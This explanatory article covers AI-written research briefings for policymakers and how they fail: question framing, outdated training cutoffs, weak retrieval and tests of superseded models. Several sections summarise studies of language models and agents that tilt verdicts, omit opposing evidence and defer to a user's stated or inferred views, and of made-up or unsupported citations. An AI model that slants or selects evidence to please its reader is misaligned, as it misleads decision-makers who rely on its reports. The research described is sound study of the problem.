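# AI briefings for policymakers on frontier research, and how they fail

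## How language models come to brief policymakers

An AI briefing is a summary of research or evidence, written wholly or partly by a language model, for someone who must make or advise on a decision. The reader may be a minister, legislator, regulator or member of their staff. Many of the questions these readers now face concern the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems and the newest research results at a given date. Most lack the training to read that research, and even more lack the time.

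The 1854 report that founded the modern British civil service made it the task of permanent officials to "advise, assist, and, to some extent, influence" ministers. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, an early 2025 paper from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, starts from that sentence and examines how the task changes when a program can write the advice.

### What a briefing is for

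A briefing lets a busy person act on evidence they have not read. It has to give them a conclusion and the reasons for it in a form they can question. Senior officials and ministers usually ask how the policy team reached its view, partly to check the quality of the work and partly to bring out the trade-offs, since evidence rarely points in one direction.

Choosing what goes into a briefing is already part of making policy. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, treat policymaking as information processing, in which information is plentiful and decision-makers' attention is scarce. They divide the work into collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting, and assume that nobody does any of these neutrally.

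Technical research is hard to brief on because its results go out of date quickly, and because what a finding means often depends on conditions that a busy reader would skip. Studies also use the same name for different measurements. For example, a legislator preparing to vote on an AI bill might ask how much AI is speeding up AI research. Correct answers could differ widely depending on whether a study measures the share of a laboratory's code that AI writes, the time a researcher saves on a given task, the extra work a whole laboratory gets through in a year, or the change in how fast new models improve.

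Suppose that AI makes coding five times faster, and that coding takes up 40% of a researcher's working time. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of the old time, and the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*), a formula computer scientists call Amdahl's law. With *f* at 40%, even instantaneous coding would give an overall speed-up of no more than 1.67. The formula assumes that researchers keep the same mix of tasks, which they may not. A briefing could describe this researcher as either "five times faster" or "one and a half times faster", and a legislator might vote differently depending on which figure it used.

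### Models, retrieval and research agents

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or a missing one, in a very large body of writing, mostly from the internet. They then train it further on smaller collections for particular tasks and adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements. When a user enters text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

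A language model samples from a range of likely tokens, so the same question can produce a different briefing on a second attempt. The probabilities come from the training text, so the model leans towards whatever that text contains most of. Fourie and colleagues compare a language model to a calculator that returns a plausible continuation instead of the correct number.

Every model also has a training cutoff, the date after which no new text went into its training. The Institute for Government points out that the newest research may fall after the cutoff, and that people had written less about recent work from before the cutoff than about older, more settled findings. The think tank concluded that models tend to give "standard" answers and miss the leading edge of a field. Its example was AI policy, where an official with good contacts would know more than the model.

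Retrieval is the usual remedy for a model's training cutoff. The system searches the web or a document store and gives the model what it finds to use in writing its answer. Redbox, a British government tool, did this with files that officials uploaded. Retrieval supplies newer text for one answer but does not change the cutoff. The model combines that text with patterns from its training, and the reader often cannot tell which sentences came from which source.

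A deep research agent is a model that searches, reads and writes over many steps to produce a long report with citations. An ordinary chatbot might run one search and answer, whereas the agent writes its own queries, uses the first results to choose what to look for next, and decides when to stop. In early 2025 the Institute for Government described such agents as a likely future development, and gave the example of a system that would search for good information on benefits reform and turn it into the first draft of advice to a minister. Several companies now sell such agents. An official who commissions a report this way makes very few of the decisions that shape it.

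### From the question to the document

Suppose a committee aide has one afternoon to prepare a note for a hearing and gives the job to a deep research agent. The work has six steps, each with its own typical failure. The aide asks a question, and the agent finds sources, chooses among them, summarizes each one, combines them into a conclusion and adds citations.

The wording of a question can bias a model's answer. "How much is AI speeding up AI research?" assumes a speed-up, and an aide whose employer has called the idea hype may well type something more pointed. Such wording risks sycophancy, a change in the model's answer caused by what the user appears to believe or want, beyond what that belief justifies as evidence. Two aides on opposite sides of the committee could then arrive at the hearing with different accounts of the same research.

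Next, the system may search for sources. If it doesn't, the model has only its training data, which ends at the cutoff. If it does, it may still find older pages, which have had longer to gather links and mentions. A briefing based on either describes an older frontier. Even a careful study of AI tools from two years ago covers only the tools of that time.

A search may return sixty pages, of which the agent opens fifteen and uses eight. Omission can happen at this stage, when the agent leaves out a source, finding or qualification that would change how a reader judges the matter. In the example, the agent might keep three company statements about rising productivity and drop the one experiment that timed people with and without the tools. The finished note would look fine, so the aide would notice the gap only if they already knew about the experiment.

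Then the model has to summarise each source in a sentence or two. Suppose a paper reports that twenty programmers at one company finished a set of short coding tasks in half the usual time. "AI doubles the speed of AI research" is shorter and easier to repeat, but it omits the number of people, the company, the kind of task and the difference between coding and research. This is overgeneralisation, stating a finding more broadly than the study supports. The arithmetic above shows roughly how much replacing "coding" with "research" can mislead a reader, even without the other omissions.

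Combining the sources is harder than condensing them because they measure different things. One gives a share of code, another gives hours saved, and a third gives researchers' own guesses about their productivity, so averaging them would be meaningless. A model can still smoothly state that AI now speeds up AI research by about half, a figure that appears in none of the sources. Such a statement is a failure of calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence are true. An honest synthesis might have to give a range or report that the evidence does not settle the question.

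The last step is to attach citations, which can go wrong in two ways. A hallucinated citation is a reference or web address that the model made up. An unsupported citation points to a real source that does not say what the briefing cites it for. The aide can catch an invented web address by clicking on it, but catching an unsupported citation requires reading the source, which the briefing was supposed to spare the aide from doing.

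Real systems do not always follow this order. An agent may return to searching after it has begun to write, and an aide may choose the papers and ask the model only to condense them. The order still matters when checking a briefing, because errors in early steps carry into later ones. An aide who verifies every citation in the final note can tell whether the sources support its sentences, but not whether the search missed a newer study.

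### How common the practice is

Penta Group, a consultancy that sells clients data on what policymakers think, surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, published in April 2026, gives the main results. 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, and six in ten use AI at least once a day. The most common purpose was background research on policies and issues (42%), followed by writing and editing statements, memos and reports (40%). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% to 57%) and less likely to avoid it in their daily work (5% to 13%).

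If six in ten use AI daily and only 27% say that it informs their perspective, then more than half of the daily users do not count it as an influence on their views. They may use it only to polish prose, or they may use it for background research that shapes their views without their noticing. A survey of this kind cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Penta Group's survey is decent evidence that the practice is common in Washington, but weak evidence of exactly how common. *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) dates the fieldwork to between February 3 and April 20, 2026, and lists "key opinion formers" among the respondents, a group Axios's description does not mention. It does not explain how Penta found its respondents, how many declined, or whether it weighted the answers. The rise from 17% to 27% is informative only if Penta drew the two samples in the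 same way. Other polls give very different results. A 2026 media-habits report carried by the trade site Agility PR put daily AI use among "D.C. policy insiders" at 96%. Results that far apart must depend heavily on whom the pollster counts as a policymaker or an insider.

In March 2026 the technology office of the Senate's Sergeant at Arms, who oversees much of the chamber's administration, approved Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for work with Senate data. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces the memo. Every Senate employee gets free use of Copilot and a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The memo's suggested uses for Copilot include summarising information, doing research and "preparing talking points and briefing material".

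According to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, the Senate had allowed chatbots since 2023, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot were the first it cleared for official data. Copilot does not search the Senate's drives or email by itself, so it can use an office's own files only when staff put the material into the prompt. The memo establishes what staff may do with the chatbots, but it is still unclear how much they use them.

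European parliaments are also adopting AI. COSAC, the conference of EU-affairs committees from the EU's parliaments, surveyed its members about AI for a report in early 2026. In COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report*, five of the 36 parliamentary chambers that answered the opening question on adoption had no plans to use AI. Eighteen chambers listed drafting or summarising documents as a purpose of their AI tools, and 16 listed research or information retrieval. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* that by July the European Parliament, which already uses AI, was about to introduce a platform with models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral.

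Some surveys give higher figures, but these cover AI use in general, which can include much besides briefing. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world body of national parliaments, gave a preliminary figure of 88% of parliaments using AI in *Implementing AI in parliaments*. Of the 19 chambers that described their tools to COSAC in more detail, 11 mentioned transcription. Euronews (2026) reported that 74% of public servants in ten countries use AI, based on a Google-sponsored survey by the polling company Public First, but only 36% of the respondents were from national government.

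### The case for using these tools

The obvious attraction is speed. The Institute for Government observes that a model can produce a written account of a topic in seconds, where an official would need hours or days. A minister can ask the model a question while also commissioning an official to look into it, and a better-informed minister can challenge officials more effectively. The institute also worries that ministers may instead pick up superficial talking points and become attached to them. In the COSAC replies, 24 of 33 chambers reported that AI had saved time in drafting or research. These are the chambers' own impressions, and the Danish parliament added that its tools were too new for anyone to know their benefits. On a separate question, 26 of 33 named accuracy or reliability as a main risk.

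For research questions, a model's breadth of reading may matter more than its speed. Fourie and colleagues write that a model can search more text than a team could read and can offer a first consolidated view for experts to critique. They also suggest using it to test a human analyst's interpretation for bias. An aide who has read four papers on AI and research productivity, all from the same laboratory, could learn a lot from a rough overview of forty.

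The tools are most promising for the many offices that have no technical staff. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that Congress lacks the staff, time and analytical capacity to fulfil its constitutional role. She was discussing public participation in lawmaking, but the shortage applies equally to reading research. Hannah O'Rourke and Edward Saperia studied the offices of Britain's 650 members of Parliament and found small, poorly supported teams with heavy workloads and high turnover. In an interview for Modern Parliament's *Where the Pacing Problem Becomes Visible*, O'Rourke suggested that AI could find relevant briefings and organise information, which would free staff to deal with constituents in person. Saperia argued that it would be a mistake for organisations this short of resources to ignore the technology.

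The office that gains most from an AI briefing is also the least able to check it, because errors in a model's output tend to sound plausible and spotting them takes knowledge of the subject. Its staff may not gain that knowledge with practice, either. The Institute for Government notes that junior officials have traditionally built expertise by gathering and synthesising evidence, which is the work that the models take over.

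Defenders of the tools can fairly argue that, for an office without experts, an imperfect AI briefing could well be better than the realistic alternatives, which are a hurried web search, a lobbyist's handout or nothing. But readers can recognize a hurried web search, and a lobbyist's handout usually names its source, whereas an AI briefing looks much the same whether or not something went wrong in producing it.

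## When the briefing agrees with the person who asked

Most people who ask for a briefing already expect a particular answer. The model can pick up that expectation from the wording of the question, an opinion typed alongside it, a label such as their party or office, or an earlier conversation.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of wording on ten models, using contested political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some paired questions differed only in a loaded term, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Others started from opposing premises, such as that immigration strains public services or that it contributes to growth. Answers moved towards the side whose language the question used, with an average gap between opposing versions of 0.74 points on a five-point scale for terms and 1.14 for premises.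 On multiple-choice questions, swapping the term reversed the side that GPT-6 Luna supported in 20.9% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 each switched sides in fewer than 1%.

Labels describing the user can also shift a model's answers. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues added an invented biography of the user, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.68 points for GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. Fu, Meng and colleagues compared the effects of labels and stated opinions across 13 models (*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2026). The models most responsive to one tended to be the least responsive to the other (a rank correlation of −0.76). Kimi K2.5 moved strongly towards the politics it associated with a label, but away from opinions that users stated.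 Neither study tested telling the model the user's job, such as "I advise the science minister", though a model could draw inferences from that too.

The influence of earlier conversations is harder for an official to notice. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) covers assistants that store a user's beliefs and decisions and retrieve them for later tasks. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compared explanations of political topics that models wrote with and without each participant's chat history, and asked the participants how closely the explanations matched their views. An aide who has spent months drafting a minister's speeches on one account could type a neutral question and still get a tailored answer.

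### Changing the verdict or changing the evidence

The asker's view can alter a briefing in two ways. The model may change its verdict, telling a hopeful minister that AI is speeding up AI research a great deal and a doubtful one that it is not. Or it may give both ministers the same cautious verdict but cite different studies to each. Fact-checking will not expose the second kind, since every sentence may be true.

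Fu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the choice of facts. They asked 13 models for short commentaries on news items built from 450 policy dilemmas, and three models, including two of the 13, judged the results. When the prompt contained no information about the user, 9% of commentaries left out one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's. The share rose to 20% when the prompt described the user's political type, 28% when it included the user's opinion, and 39% when it included both. The share of commentaries that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 49%. Commentaries with these faults also tended to show larger shifts in stance. The exact percentages warrant some caution because, in a check on 100 responses, the judges' ratings of political stance correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63).

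### Measuring sycophancy with matched prompts

A briefing that agrees with its reader may be right. To find out whether the reader's view caused the agreement, a tester needs matched prompts that ask the same question with and without that view. *THESIS-MoE* (Hassani, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as a change in the answer caused by the stated belief, so agreement does not count if the model would have given the same answer anyway.

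Two matched prompts still leave a difficulty, because a well-informed person's belief in something is a reason to think it a little more likely. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses three prompts. The first asks for the probability of an outcome and mentions nobody's opinion. The second adds that a named third party believes the outcome will occur, and the third replaces that person with "I". The change in the answer from the first prompt to the second measures the effect of anyone holding the belief, and the change from the second to the third measures the extra effect of the belief being the user's.

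BASIL measures each step in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and the user step is

log(*p*_user / (1 − *p*_user)) − log(*p*_third / (1 − *p*_third)).

Suppose a model estimates a 50% chance that AI has doubled the pace of research at leading laboratories. It raises its estimate to 60% if the user says that someone called Maria believes it has, and to 80% if the user says "I believe it has". In log-odds, using natural logarithms, the three estimates are 0, 0.41 and 1.39. Mentioning Maria's belief therefore adds 0.41, and only the further 0.98 is due to the belief being the user's. Atwell and colleagues point out that even the first increase may include some sycophancy, because a user who mentions a supporter of only one side may be hinting at a preference.

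Their tests covered forecasts of how conversations would end and judgements about morality and cultural acceptability. When they asked each model directly for a probability, the user step was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which would move a 50% estimate to about 52%, and 1.16 for the smallest Llama model, which would move it to about 76%. For GPT-4o-mini, most of the total shift of 0.40 came from the third-party step, so a simple before-and-after test would have greatly overstated its deference to the user.

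A second BASIL measure compares the model's answer with the one Bayes' rule gives from its other stated probabilities. Sycophancy usually increased the error in models that already overreacted to evidence, but sometimes reduced it in models that underreacted, only because the sycophancy offset the underreaction.

A prompt that states no opinion may not be a neutral baseline either. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that models guess the politics of an asker who has revealed nothing. One of its tests had models state which answer they thought the asker wanted.

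### When deferring to the user is reasonable

A minister may know something that the model does not, perhaps from a visit to a laboratory or an unpublished figure, and a model that ignored all such information would be a poor adviser. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that deference to users is part of a general and mostly useful tendency to revise answers in response to new text. They argue that it becomes a fault when the model gives an unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves.

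In one experiment, four frontier models received multiple-choice questions they could already answer, along with a claim in favour of a wrong option, attributed to different sources. The models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, which agrees with BASIL. But they followed apparently credible sources, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's.

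Another comparison included questions that the models had first answered wrongly, where the user or source suggested the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of Opus's apparent independence was a general reluctance to change its answer. When a credible source made the suggestion, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

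This defence works better for a briefing's conclusions than for its choice of evidence. A minister's opinion might bear slightly on whether AI is speeding up research, but it has no bearing on what a published experiment measured or whether a briefing should mention the experiment.

### Why training encourages agreement

Developers commonly train chatbots on human approval. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Shapira and colleagues summarise earlier research finding that both people and the models that predict their preferences tend to give higher ratings to answers that affirm what the person already thinks, so training rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. Nobody has to intend this, and a company that tracks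 user satisfaction may see little reason to correct it.

Approval is probably not the whole explanation. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions. Training on approval could still have taught the models to give users' statements too much weight, even when the user wouldn't see the answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests other possible causes. For instance, a model may treat a stated hypothesis as a request for supporting examples, or continue a conversation in whatever way best fits what the user has already written.

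### How well-chosen examples mislead a careful reader

Batista and Griffiths also worked out what selected evidence does to a reader who reasons correctly. Let *p*(*h* | *d*₀) be the reader's belief in each hypothesis *h* after some initial evidence *d*₀. The reader tells a chatbot one hypothesis, *h*\*, and receives a new example, *d*₁. An unbiased chatbot would draw the example from the real world, and over many rounds the reader's beliefs would move towards the truth. A sycophantic one draws it from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the examples to expect if *h*\* were true. The reader, unaware of this, updates as though the example were independent:

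*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

Each reader grows surer of the hypothesis they happened to name, but readers as a group get no closer to the truth, because belief averaged over the hypotheses they might name is the same after the exchange as before it. This happens even without wishful thinking, as long as readers mistakenly assume that the chatbot did not choose its examples to fit their hypothesis.

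To test the prediction, the researchers recruited 557 adults online for a rule-discovery game. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then supplied another sequence. Participants made their final guess by the end of the third round. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but 2-4-6 invites narrower guesses such as "increases by two". For one group, the model had instructions to confirm the guess with sequences like 8-10-12. For a second, it had instructions to contradict the guess with sequences like 2-8-14, which also obey the true rule. A third group saw random even numbers. A fourth used GPT-5.1 with no instructions on choosing sequences, and a fifth used a version told to be enthusiastic and validating.

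Of the people who saw random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 14.1% in the contradicting group, 11.8% in the validating group, 8.4% in the confirming group and 5.9% with ordinary GPT-5.1. Average confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming group and 5.4 points with ordinary GPT-5.1. It fell by 20.6 points in the contradicting group and by 56.8 points in the random group, where most people also failed to find the rule.

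The comparison between ordinary GPT-5.1 and random sequences was exploratory, and more people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting groups could be due to chance. A five-minute number puzzle is also very different from a ministerial decision, and participants had no expertise or political commitments at stake. None of the studies cited here tested real policymakers.

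### Search agents and long reports

Retrieval might help, since an agent that looks things up can discover that the user is wrong. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with small collections of documents about fictional people and events. In one version of each question, the user named a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. The table gives the effect of that wrong guess, in percentage points, compared with the same question without it. Negative numbers are slight improvements.

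| Model | Fall in correct answers | Fall in searches that found opposing evidence | Fall in cases where the agent opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
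| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the documents that contradicted the user. Luna often repeated the wrong name the user had given in its queries, and the search tool matched keywords, so the failures may have come as much from repeating that name as from a preference for agreeing with the user. Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing documents but often did not open them. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax generally opened them and still gave more wrong answers.

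Sonnet 5 readily adopted users' suggestions in Shapira and colleagues' multiple-choice test but showed no detectable effect here. The tests differ in several ways, but one plausible reason is that the agent could consult documents and the user had asked it to check. An official should not assume that a model's score for sycophancy in conversation carries over to research with sources, or the reverse.

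Evidence on full research reports is older and less direct. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 debate questions to commercial tools in August 2025. Many had a built-in slant, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. They counted an answer as one-sided if it lacked either statements for the question's premise or statements against it. Among the deep research tools, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Copilot's Think Deeper mode. They call this sycophantic, and show GPT-5 writing one-sided reports for opposite framings of the same debate. But the overall percentages do not establish sycophancy, because the study lacked a neutral version of every question to show how many answers would have been one-sided anyway.

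*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how finding one supporting document early can lead an agent to write similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before it finds any counterevidence. The study concerns the order of search results, not users' beliefs, but a leading question could start the same process. The resulting report might correctly summarise and cite every source it used and still omit the counterevidence.

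### Two ministers and one question

Suppose one minister expects AI to transform research and asks, "Why is AI speeding up AI research so quickly?" A colleague who suspects hype asks, "Isn't the claim that AI speeds up AI research exaggerated?" Both use the same agent on the same day, with access to the same literature. The first minister's report leads with the share of code that AI writes and researchers' own estimates of the time they save. The colleague's report leads with a timed experiment that found little gain and the work that AI tools leave untouched.

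Two ministers with opposite views might each start out 60% sure of their own, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Each reads three findings and reasonably judges every one to be twice as likely if their own view is right. Three doublings raise the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%. Both ministers are now very confident in their opposite views, though neither has read anything false. Their mistake was to treat the findings as a fair sample of the research when their own questions had helped to select them.

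### Neutral wording and other remedies

The easiest thing for staff to change is the question. Neither minister's version is neutral. A better request would be: "Has the use of AI changed the pace of AI research? Give the main measurements, including any that found no change or a slowdown." In controlled experiments at the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found that phrasing affects how sycophantic a model is. The title of their paper, *Ask Don't Tell*, sums up the practical advice. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a similar finding, that sycophancy rises as the user moves from a question to a statement to a conviction.

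Xiao and Yu's experiment indicates how much neutral rewording might help. Removing the wrong guess from the prompt, which is one form of it, raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points and had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5's. Staff would also need to switch off memory or use a fresh account, because neutral wording cannot remove a label or an old conversation that the system supplies in the background. Neutral wording also doesn't correct any bias in the model itself.

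Telling a model not to be sycophantic is unreliable. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that this instruction left sycophancy largely unchanged in many cases and increased it in some models. The Claude models responded best, but they improved only partly. More specific instructions have mixed results. When Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, accuracy after a wrong guess rose by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next. With the same instruction, MiniMax opened opposing evidence more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

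Developers can also intervene in the model itself. Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model to give probabilities consistent with its own earlier ones. This cut the user step from 1.16 to 0.12 when they asked for a single direct estimate, but only from 0.35 to 0.22 when they used repeated sampling. In both cases the model became more responsive to third parties. Hassani and colleagues edited the internal activity of three open models and removed up to 90% of the shift that a stated belief caused, but the models lost some general knowledge.

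Shapira and colleagues found a similar drawback to anti-sycophancy instructions. In frontier models, reductions in deference to the user had a correlation of 0.87 with reductions in deference to credible sources. A ministry that chose a tool only because it resists users could end up with one that also resists corrections. For important decisions, staff can instead ask the question from both ministers' positions and compare the reports, starting with the studies that appear in only one.

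## When the briefing describes an older frontier

Even a neutrally worded question can get an answer about last year's technology. A model finishes training months before its public release, a search may rank older pages above newer ones, and many of the papers it finds report tests of models that better ones had already overtaken. These delays add up, so a briefing from December 2026 could rest on a paper from early 2026 that reports mid-2025 tests of a 2024 model.

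### Models that misjudge what they know

Developers usually publish a training cutoff, but the date is a poor guide to how well a model can answer questions about the months before it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the published dates with the models' own answers and with the results of a test on dated events. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 with a stated cutoff of January 2025. The model's own answer was April 2024, and the test detected shifts in its performance at February 2023 and December 2024. Claude 3 Opus's answer was 2021, though Anthropic's date was August 2023. A chatbot's answer about how current it is can therefore be wrong by many months.

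*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. Each model first chose among several possible values. In a separate question, it chose a value and also whether to say it knew the answer or was guessing. On facts that a simple trick, such as repeating the previous month's figure, would not get right, GPT-5 picked the right value 76% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. But it claimed to know 38% of the facts, and it was correct on 61% of those it said it did not know.

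Llama-3.3-70B overstated how recent its knowledge was, which is the more dangerous mistake in a briefing. Its accuracy on monthly prices and interest rates fell to chance after mid-2021, long before its stated cutoff of December 2023, but its answers still claimed knowledge of them up to early 2023. Such figures are probably harder to recall than the name of a new product, so its knowledge of other subjects may extend later.

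A model's apparent confidence does not help much either. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six small models who held posts that change hands often, such as head of government or head coach. Standard measures of confidence and consistency scored 0.49 to 0.56 at spotting facts that had changed since a model's cutoff, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity scored 0.80 to 0.93. That activity therefore contained some information about which facts were likely to have changed, but the models' apparent confidence did not reflect it. A developer could use this information to decide when to run a search, but someone typing into a chatbot has no access to it.

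These studies also lag behind the frontier. Qian and colleagues' October 2026 paper tests GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. None of the models in Elbadry and colleagues' study has a cutoff later than June 2024. Newer models may judge themselves more accurately.

### What search repairs

Retrieval can make up for an old training cutoff, so *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) criticises publishers' policies that blame a model's incomplete picture of a topic on its training date alone. Lin would instead ask whether the particular system uses current retrieval and how anyone verifies its key claims.

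Search corrects most outdated answers about simple facts. For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after mid-February 2026, the latest cutoff reported by any of their models' developers. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna got 23.3% of open questions right. With its own web search, it got 93.5% of the questions it answered right. Seven model set-ups using a fixed list of search results scored between 85.8% and 95.4%.

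Many of the remaining errors coincided with shallow reading. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its searches and relied on the short extracts in the results list. One prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Enrique Lores had taken the job on 1 March, but Luna ran a single search containing Chriss's name, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing PayPal's website.

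Across the seven set-ups, answers that relied only on extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page. Putting the right page in the prompt helped further. On 50 claims about sport, Gemma 4 endorsed 14 outdated ones when it had to find the page and none when the prompt included it. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, still endorsed 8 of 49.

Research questions, unlike the question of who runs PayPal, rarely have one current answer. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 harder questions about fast-changing subjects. GPT-5.4 did best, scoring 48.6% without search and 70.1% with it. The researchers traced the failures of the two strongest models and found that the main problem was that the models had the evidence they needed but followed incorrect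 pages that conflicted with it.

Always preferring the newest page would not solve this. In a controlled version of the test, GPT-5.4 mini lost 6.3 points when the researchers mixed in outdated pages, and 15.3 when they also added pages, often newer ones, that answered a slightly different question. A briefing on how much AI is speeding up AI research is prone to this confusion, because a recent page about coding speed can look like an update to an older one about research speed.

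Sometimes the search never finds the newer work. Hu and colleagues list fresh pages ranking below outdated ones as one type of failure. Older papers have had more time to gather citations, just as older pages have had more time to gather links, so a tool that follows citations from paper to paper keeps arriving at older work. The search system in *Structurally-bounded Agentic Graph Exploration for Evidence-Grounded Scholarly DeepSearch* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying each link's relevance score by age^(−β), where age is the age of the paper it leads to. With β at 0.5, a four-year-old paper gets half the weight of an equally relevant one-year-old paper.

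Models also tend to choose older work when they pick references themselves. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that this tendency was usually strongest for papers cited as a contrast, where GPT-5.1 chose papers that were on average 2.8 years older than those human authors chose.

### A literature that tests superseded models

Even the newest papers may contain old evidence. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) set out to measure how far the models in published tests trail the best ones available. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model" and "ChatGPT", and found 112,303 candidate records. They then used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result.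 Medicine was the largest named field, and the others were law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

For distance from the frontier they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each paper's gap is

gap = score of the best model publicly available on the test date − score of the best model the paper tested.

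A paper that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) when the best available model was Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9) would have a gap of 7.9 points. Across the 12,668 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, slightly less than the roughly 12 points between major model generations. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication.

Part of the gap comes from age, and part from testing a developer's cheaper model when its stronger one was already on sale. Vague reporting may also contribute. The audit classed 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026 as testing nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 33 named such a model. Most of the others gave only the name "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor inferred the version from the date instead, the overall median fell to 9.01.

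### How far the headline depends on dates

The timing of the tests matters much more to the result, but only 18.4% of the 4,757 full texts gave an evaluation date. For the rest, the audit assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84, while assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83, because the frontier had advanced less at earlier test dates.

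The 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score needed no such assumption, and their median gap was 3.52. The typical gap at the time of testing may therefore be much smaller than the headline figure. However, the 746 are not a random sample. Among the full texts, 28% of medical papers gave a date, compared with only 5% of coding papers. The direction of the finding is more certain than its size, because the median gap stayed positive and kept growing under every delay that Gringras and Salahshoor tried, and on two other capability scales.

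The lower figure offers only limited reassurance to someone reading a briefing, because the audit measures the gap on the day of the test. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period the audit covers. At that pace, a paper that was 3.52 points behind when its authors ran their tests would be about 16 points behind a year later, perhaps around the time it came out.

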